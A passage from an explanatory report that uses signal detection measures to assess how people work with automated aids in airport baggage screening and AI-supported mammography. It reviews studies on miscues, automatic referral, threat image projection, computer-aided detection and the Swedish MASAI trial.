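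Surprisingly, half as many miscues did as much harm. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners who saw only miscues learned to search for something else when an alarm looked wrong, and that the mixture of errors was harder to adapt to. Alternatively, the group with both kinds of error may have been slightly less able to begin with. It also had the lowest hit rate for bombs, though the difference was not significant, and nobody tested the groups without an aid.

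At a checkpoint, far fewer knife bags would get a wrong alarm. If the aid gave a wrong alarm on 7% of them, a fall in detection of 16 to 32 percentage points on those bags would mean one or two more missed knives in every 100. At 20%, it would mean three to six. Huegli and colleagues expect miscues to mislead people more when targets are rare, so the loss could be larger at work.

How miscues distract people is still unclear. The researchers suggest that a wrong frame might make the screener stop searching early, but response times did not differ between groups. Time spent checking the frame could have cancelled out the time saved by stopping early. Eye tracking could help to separate these two effects.

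Screeners complied with fewer wrong alarms when all the wrong alarms were miscues. Huegli and colleagues take this as evidence that people recognised miscues and adjusted to them. But a response counted as compliance only if the screener rejected the bag and clicked on the framed area. Screeners who noticed a gun elsewhere in the bag and clicked on it would count as not complying, even if they never judged whether the alarm was right. Compliance could therefore have fallen more because screeners saw the guns and knives than because they were good at judging alarms.

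Trust did not depend on where the wrong alarms appeared. It averaged about 3 on a seven-point scale in all groups. This was lower than in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019), where the aid made false alarms and miscues but never missed a target. Huegli and colleagues think screeners judged the aid mainly by how well it detected bombs.

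### Judging alarms or referring every alarmed bag

An airport can prevent screeners from ignoring alarms by using *automatic referral*, which sends every bag with an alarm to a second search. The screener then decides only whether to send other bags as well. Without automatic referral, the screener looks at the framed area and may clear the bag.

Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, compared both arrangements with unaided screening in two experiments at two international airports. Experienced screeners detected complete bombs well without the aid, and it helped them only with bare explosives. Screeners with less than a year's experience detected both kinds of threat substantially better with the aid. Automatic referral led to better detection than having screeners judge the alarms or giving them no aid. It also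 produced slightly more false alarms, which the researchers considered acceptable in practice.

Automatic referral is the "either may report a target" rule from the theory of ideal use. Because screeners can no longer discard the aid's alarms, the team's hit rate and false alarm rate must both be at least as high as the aid's. In the 2020 experiment, screeners with the first aid could have found at most about 57% of bare explosives. The second aid, which had the same d' and a stricter cutoff, would guarantee 60% with automatic referral.

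The first aid would be hard to use this way because it would send a fifth of harmless bags to a second search. CASRA considers that impractical, but cites simulations in which a checkpoint could search 5% of bags without extra staff. Aids based on computed tomography, which builds a three-dimensional image from X-rays, should make referral easier. Huegli and colleagues mention hit rates of at least 80% and false alarm rates of 5% or less, which correspond to a d' of at least about 2.5.

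To deal with miscues, the 2025 paper recommends sending every alarmed bag to a second search, while its authors' summary in CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 34* (2025) recommends telling screeners to inspect the whole image after an alarm. Referral is more dependable if someone opens the bag during the second search. If the second search is only a swab for traces of explosive, it will not find a knife, so the screener still needs to inspect the rest of the image. The experiment did not test either instruction.

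In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) had students look for guns, knives, scissors and cutters in a subway screening task, with an aid that worked in three ways. It displayed either "danger" or "safe", added the intermediate messages "warning" and "possible safe", or hid every image it classified as safe, so that the student checked only the alarms. Zhou calls the third method an automated decision. Airport researchers use the same term for automatic referral, which has the opposite effect. Hiding images applies the "both must report a target" rule, so nobody can correct the aid's misses.

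The difference is easy to see with an aid that has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false alarm rate of 0.10, and a person with a d' of 2 who leans neither way. If they err independently, the results are:

| Arrangement | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every alarmed bag goes to a second search | 0.98 | 0.24 | 2.84 |
| The person sees only alarmed bags | 0.76 | 0.02 | 2.84 |
| The person judges every bag and uses the aid ideally | 0.93 | 0.07 | 2.95 |

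Both forms of automation come close to the ideal d', but one misses 2% of targets and the other 24%. Hiding images saves the most work and might suit a task where misses do little harm.

Zhou's participants seem to have understood the risk. When the aid was right on 70% of images, their trust was lowest in the mode that hid images, which would have hidden nine of every 30 targets. When the aid was right on 90%, they trusted that mode most, although it would still have hidden three of every 30. Most of the differences in trust were not significant. Zhou did not compare d' in this mode with d' in the other two, although one could score the final answers in the same way.

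For the simple alarm, Zhou reports how much the team's d' exceeded the aid's and estimates that most students had an unaided d' of about 2. The last column gives the best d' a student with that unaided d' could reach, according to Meyer and Kuchar's formula.

| Aid is right on | d' of aid alone | d' of team | Best possible d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of images | 1.05 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 80% of images | 1.68 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
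| 90% of images | 2.56 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

The team beat the weakest aid by 70%, which Zhou attributes to a large human contribution. But the team's d' of 1.8 is lower than the 2 that students would supposedly have reached alone, so the aid may have made them worse. The experiment had no unaided block, so it can't confirm this.

The intermediate messages made no significant difference with the two weaker aids. With the best aid, they were associated with a much lower d' (1.87 rather than 2.8), well below the aid's own 2.56. Zhou suggests that the extra messages caused confusion and recommends graded alarms only for less reliable aids. But confusion about the intermediate messages can hardly explain the whole difference, since they appeared on only about 16 images in 100. If students had no bias toward either response, the lower d' means about ten more errors per 100 images, so many of the extra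 errors probably occurred on images with a clear "danger" or "safe" message.

With six students at each level of reliability, one or two people could have produced much of this result. Zhou also excluded a student for being less accurate than the aid, reasoning that he must have misunderstood or disobeyed the instructions. Disuse often makes people less accurate than the aid, so excluding them for it makes a team look better than it is.

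### What the simulations leave out

Targets were much more common in these experiments than at a checkpoint, appearing in 24% of images in the 2025 experiment and 30% in the subway task. Airports raise the share of bags with a prohibited item to about 2–4% by inserting fictional threats and running covert tests, and only 1–2% of bags contain real or simulated explosives. If 1.5% of bags contained a target, the same aids would have much lower predictive values.

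| Aid's hit rate | Aid's false alarm rate | Positive predictive value in the experiment | Positive predictive value at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.14 |

If compliance keeps falling as predictive value falls, screeners at work will ignore a larger share of alarms than they did in the simulations. The experiments tested no aid with a predictive value as low as these, so we can only guess how much larger the share will be. Low prevalence also makes people more conservative and may shorten their search, with or without an aid.

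The sessions were also short. In the 2025 experiment, the whole session took about 90 minutes before the screeners' shift, with a break halfway through the test. Screeners knew the aid's hit and false alarm rates and had just practised with it on 66 images, learning the right answer after each one. A single session can't show whether a screener who works with the same aid for a year becomes bored with it or learns which objects set it off.

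Mistakes endangered nobody, and no passengers were waiting. This could shift a screener's cutoff in either direction. Screeners may reject bags more readily when nobody has to open them, or clear them more readily when no bomb can go off. Hit rates and compliance in a simulation therefore poorly predict hit rates and compliance at work. The gap between a person's cutoffs after an alarm and after silence should be more useful, because the ideal gap doesn't depend on prevalence or on how serious each kind of error is. Real people might still change the gap when the stakes are higher.

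The aid's errors may also be unrealistic even when the images are realistic. In the 2025 experiment, the researchers placed the alarms by hand with the help of X-ray experts, so they decided which bombs the aid would miss. A real algorithm may tend to miss the same badly positioned or well-hidden bombs that screeners miss. Screeners would then find a smaller share of the bombs it missed than in the simulation, where they found 60% or more.

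## Evidence from working systems

Unlike an experimenter, a screening service usually doesn't know which images contain a target. In the thousand-image example, the person using the aid found 76 of the 100 targets and raised 36 false alarms. A real service would examine those 112 reported cases and learn which ones contained targets, but it wouldn't check the 888 cleared cases, so it wouldn't find the 24 missed targets. The service could calculate that 68% of the team's reports were right, but a team that found only 38 targets and raised 18 false alarms would have the same percentage.

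Undetected misses distort the hit rate badly but barely change the false alarm rate. Treating every cleared case as harmless adds the 24 misses to the 900 harmless cases, so the false alarm rate comes out as 36 in 924 (0.039) instead of 36 in 900 (0.040). The difficulty is therefore in counting the misses. Breast screening programmes wait for missed cancers to become apparent, while airports plant known targets.

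### Cancers that appear between screening rounds

Breast screening programmes invite women back at regular intervals. If a mammogram looks suspicious, the programme recalls the woman for more tests, and a recall that finds no cancer is a false alarm. A breast cancer diagnosed after a clear result but before the next screening counts as a miss. This report calls it a "between-round cancer" or, as medical papers do, an *interval cancer*. Medical papers also call the hit rate "sensitivity" and one minus the false alarm rate "specificity". The figures below are hit and false alarm rates, and "sensitivity" in this report still means d'.

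This way of counting misses errs in both directions. A cancer found between rounds may have been overlooked on the mammogram, or it may be new and fast-growing (Science Media Centre Spain, *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves*, 2026). Other overlooked cancers grow too slowly to cause symptoms before the next round, and if the next mammogram reveals them, they are recorded as hits. Hit rates also depend on the length of follow-up, so those from the American studies below, which counted cancers for one year after each mammogram, are not comparable with those from the Swedish trial, which counted them for two.

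Researchers can re-examine earlier mammograms to check how many cancers found between screening rounds had been overlooked. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* mixed 31 of these earlier mammograms with 89 from women without cancer. Cancer had clearly been overlooked in 11 of the 31, and the other 20 showed only minimal signs of it. Nineteen radiologists read the set with and without software that marks suspicious areas. With the marks, they recalled 42% of the women with cancer instead of 32%, and 24% of the women without cancer instead of 17%. The pooled rates give a d' of 0.49 without marks and 0.51 with them, while c fell from 0.71 to 0.45. The marks made readers more willing to recall women but, as far as these figures show, hardly better at choosing whom to recall.

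### Threat images projected into real bags

Many airports measure how well screeners detect threats by using *threat image projection*, in which software inserts a pre-recorded X-ray of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The software adjusts the threat's colour and brightness to suit the objects it overlaps. The screener judges the image during normal work and then gets feedback. Since the airport knows which images contain an inserted threat, it can calculate a hit rate without waiting to discover real threats that screeners missed.

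Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, cite typical hit rates of 80% to 90% for projected threats and found 88% at the European airport they studied. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before resuming work. If only the hit rate is checked, screeners can meet the minimum by adopting a more liberal cutoff. A screener who finds 88% of projected threats has a d' of 2.82 if they reject 5% of harmless bags, but only 2.46 if they reject 10%. The airport could estimate the false alarm rate from how often screeners reject ordinary bags, because almost none of them contain a threat.

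Projection also changes the task it measures. It makes targets less rare, which weakens the low-prevalence effect, and airports use it partly for that reason. Suppose that one bag in 10,000 holds a real threat and that projection raises the total to one bag in 50. For a screener who cares equally about finding real and projected threats, the ideal β drops from 9,999 to 49. If the screener's d' is 2.5, the ideal cutoff becomes 2.1 standard deviations more liberal. Real screeners probably shift much less, but the hit rate is still measured on people who expect projected threats. They would presumably find a smaller share of threats at a checkpoint without projection.

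The measured hit rate may also be too high because some projected threats look artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images taken from the airport's machines. The screeners judged that about a third either had a visible flaw, such as a gun that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed a threat where no attacker would hide one. That share was 65% for threats among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats in bags. If screeners caught every unrealistic threat, an overall hit rate of 88% would mean a hit rate of 82% for realistic ones. Familiarity with the images could raise the measured hit rate further, since the airport had used each threat image an average of about 376 times in a year.

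An automated aid at the checkpoint will give no alarm for the threat if the software adds it only to the screener's display, after the aid has analysed the bag. The hit rate would then show how well screeners find threats that the aid has missed. To measure the screener and the aid together, the airport has to put the combined image through the aid as well.

### Computer marks on mammograms

In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. By 2008, radiologists used it for 74% of the screening mammograms paid for by Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*). The approval rested on promising results from selected test sets, but later evidence from ordinary practice was much less favourable.

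Researchers compared results at seven American facilities before and after they introduced the software between 1998 and 2002. They linked 116,086 mammograms to cancer registries, so they could count cancers diagnosed within a year of a negative result.

| | Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 4.15 | 0.804 | 0.098 | 2.15 | 0.22 |
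| With the software | 4.20 | 0.840 | 0.128 | 2.13 | 0.07 |

The number of cancers found barely changed, but the facilities recalled 132 women per 1,000 instead of 101, and biopsies rose by a fifth. The rise in the hit rate was not significant, while the rise in false alarms was far too large to be chance. Under the equal-spread model, readers only moved their cutoff. With a slope of 0.5, d_a rises slightly, from 1.90 to 1.98, though nobody has shown that this slope fits mammograms. The researchers estimated that the software led to about 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer found.

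This result is unsurprising given the software's design. It put up to four marks on an average mammogram, and radiologists saw nearly 2,000 false marks for every mark on a cancer. An ideal user should hardly change their cutoff in response to a mark that common.

The researchers also reported that the area under the ROC curve was significantly lower with the software (0.871) than without it (0.919). The d' values stayed steady, but they come from a different comparison. The researchers estimated the areas from radiologists' graded assessments at the seven facilities and 36 others that never used the software, and adjusted for differences between patients, radiologists and facilities. The d' values in the table use only recall decisions at the seven facilities. They are also imprecise, because only 156 women with cancer had mammograms read with the software. The 95% interval for the hit rate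 with the software alone allows a d' from 1.88 to 2.38. The extra false alarms are well established, and a loss of discrimination is possible.

A larger follow-up, summarised in NEJM Clinician, covered 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres between 1998 and 2006 and found a much smaller change. Where centres introduced the software, false alarms rose from 8.1% to 8.6% of women without cancer, and the hit rate did not change. Perhaps the first seven facilities were unusual, or perhaps radiologists later learned to ignore more of the marks.

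Lehman and colleagues studied digital mammograms, which had largely replaced film by the end of their study. They compared 495,818 mammograms read with the software to 129,807 read without it between 2003 and 2009. Of the 271 radiologists, 107 had read some mammograms each way, so the researchers could also compare the same radiologists' performance with and without the software.

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
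|---|---|---|---|---|
| All radiologists, without software | 0.873 | 0.086 | 2.51 | 0.11 |
| All radiologists, with software | 0.853 | 0.084 | 2.43 | 0.16 |
| The 107, without software | 0.896 | 0.104 | 2.52 | 0.00 |
| The 107, with software | 0.833 | 0.093 | 2.29 | 0.18 |

The number of cancers found was again the same, 4.1 per 1,000 with or without the software. Between-round cancers were slightly more common with it (0.76 per 1,000, compared with 0.62), though chance could explain this. The first two rows of the table use rates adjusted for differences between the women. With the software, the raw counts give a false alarm rate of 0.099 and a d' of 2.33, so the groups look equal partly because of the adjustment.

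Among the 107 radiologists, the lower hit rate with the software was statistically significant. With the software, their cutoff was also stricter and their d' lower. At a slope of 0.5, d_a was 2.06 with the software and 2.39 without it. In the ROC analysis of the 135 radiologists who had read at least one mammogram with cancer, the average height of the curve over the false alarm rates that occurred in practice was also lower with the software (0.84) than without it (0.88).

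One explanation is that radiologists relied too much on the software when it marked nothing. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which radiologists were less likely to report certain visible lesions if the software had not marked them. But they advise caution about their own result for the 107 radiologists because it comes from a subgroup. These radiologists read only about 46,000 mammograms without the software, which would include about 230 cancers at the study's overall cancer rate.

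In the two American comparisons, the cutoff became more liberal at the seven facilities but stricter among the 107 radiologists. Neither comparison provides evidence that the software meaningfully improved discrimination.

### AI-supported screening in Sweden, Germany and England

Newer software scores the whole mammogram for its risk of cancer. The main test so far is the MASAI trial. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (2025) reports that the trial recruited women at four sites in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two arrangements.

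In the standard arrangement, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other arrangement, an AI system first gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 to 10, marks on suspicious areas.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. In the table below, the numbers of cancers found are calculated from the paper's hit rates and its counts of cancers diagnosed between screening rounds.

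| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Between-round cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Hit rate | 0.805 | 0.738 |
| False alarm rate | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| d' | 3.03 | 2.81 |
| c | 0.66 | 0.77 |

Each arrangement recalled about 20 women per 1,000. Because the false alarm rates are the same, the higher hit rate with AI means better discrimination whatever the slope of the ROC curve. This result is much better than the older software's. The 95% intervals for the hit rates correspond to a d' of 2.89 to 3.17 with AI and 2.66 to 2.95 without it. These ranges overlap a little, although the difference in hit rates is significant (p = 0.031).

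The evidence about misses is weaker. The rate of between-round cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's goal of showing that AI-supported reading was not more than 20% worse, but it does not show that AI-supported reading leaves fewer cancers to appear between rounds. The AI group had fewer invasive between-round cancers (75 versus 89) and fewer large ones (38 versus 48), but Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive only.

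The higher hit rate therefore comes mostly from the additional cancers found at screening. Cancers found at screening or between rounds totaled 7.9 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.7 in the standard group. Random assignment should have made the true numbers nearly equal. Chance may explain part of the gap, but the standard group probably also had cancers that its readers missed and that did not surface within two years, so its hit rate does not count them. The next table shows what the measures would be if both groups had the same true number of cancers.

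| Cancers present per 1,000 women | Hit rate with AI | Hit rate without | d' with AI | d' without | c with AI | c without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As counted (7.9 and 6.7) | 0.81 | 0.74 | 3.03 | 2.81 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| 7.9 in both groups | 0.81 | 0.62 | 3.03 | 2.49 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| 12 in both groups | 0.53 | 0.41 | 2.25 | 1.95 | 1.04 | 1.19 |

The AI-supported arrangement has the higher d' in every row, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single d' value. The d' of 3.03 is best read as an upper estimate, because readers in the AI group must also have missed some slow-growing cancers.

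The value of finding the additional cancers is partly a medical question. For every seven extra cancers found at screening, there was about one fewer between rounds. Some of the other six may have been caught a round early, which could spare women harsher treatment, and some might never have caused harm. Later rounds should help distinguish these possibilities, because a group whose cancers were caught early should have fewer to find next time. In The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*, Kristina Lång, the trial's lead researcher, points out that between-round cancers serve as a substitute for deaths, which take much longer to count. The researchers also note that the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and that most of its radiologists were experienced.

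Similar evidence on detection comes from ordinary screening at 12 sites in Germany, where 463,094 women had mammograms between July 2021 and February 2023. The 119 radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used an AI system and 5.7 when they did not. After adjustment, the rate was 17.6% higher with AI (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). A hit rate, d' or c cannot be calculated from a detection rate without a count of misses. The radiologists also chose when to use the AI. If they tended to use it for women whose mammograms looked more worrying, the detection rate would have been higher with AI even if the software had no effect.

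An even larger trial has started in England and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### What field studies can show about dependence

All these figures describe the team's final answers. To judge whether radiologists relied on the software the right amount, an evaluator would also need the software's classification of each case and a measure of how the same radiologists read without it.

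A before-and-after comparison provides an unaided baseline, but other things may change at the same time. At the seven American facilities, the patients and radiologists were similar in both periods, and the results held when the researchers left out the first three months of use. The researchers still acknowledge that an unmeasured factor could have caused the change. Comparing each of the 107 radiologists' results with and without the software removes differences in skill between people, but not differences between workplaces, because the radiologists used the software at some sites and not at others.

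The MASAI trial is much stronger evidence because randomisation deals with both problems. But it compared two whole screening arrangements. In one, the AI set how many people read each mammogram and also gave them advice, and the number of readers can change the results even if nobody takes the advice.

Suppose that every radiologist has a hit rate of 0.70 and a false alarm rate of 0.01, and that a woman is recalled if any reader is suspicious. The software sends 85% of the mammograms with cancer and 10% of those without it to a second reader. Suppose also that the readers never look at the software's scores or marks, and that all errors are independent.

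| Arrangement | Readings per 1,000 women | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers for every mammogram | 2,000 | 0.91 | 0.020 | 3.40 |
| Software chooses which get a second reader | about 1,100 | 0.88 | 0.011 | 3.46 |

In this invented case d' rises slightly and the work falls by almost half, although the readers do not depend on the aid. The benefit in Sweden could have come from such sorting, from readers looking harder at mammograms with high scores, from the marks, or from some mixture. A British randomised trial of the older software has the same limitation. It compared one reader using the marks with two readers working without them, and *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* concludes that one reader with the marks could be an alternative to two without. We can infer little from this about how well the single reader used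 the marks, because the result also depends on how much a second reader would have added.

A few clinical studies recorded the radiologist's opinion before the marks appeared. In this design, which Lehman and colleagues call "sequential reading", the radiologist records an interpretation, looks at the marks immediately afterwards, and records another. An evaluator can then score only the disagreements. However, radiologists may take less care over the first interpretation if they know the marks will follow, and rare targets make the samples very small. One study that Lehman and colleagues cite had 12,860 patients. At five cancers per 1,000, it would include about 65 cancers, and a radiologist who found 85% of them unaided would leave only about ten that the marks could help find.

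Airports could use projected threats to make up for the shortage of targets. If a checkpoint projects threats before the aid analyses the image, it could hide the aid's verdict from the screener on a random share of bags, both with and without projected threats. An evaluator could then measure the same screeners' hit and false alarm rates with and without advice, under ordinary working conditions, and compare each screener's shifts in cutoff with the ideal ones.
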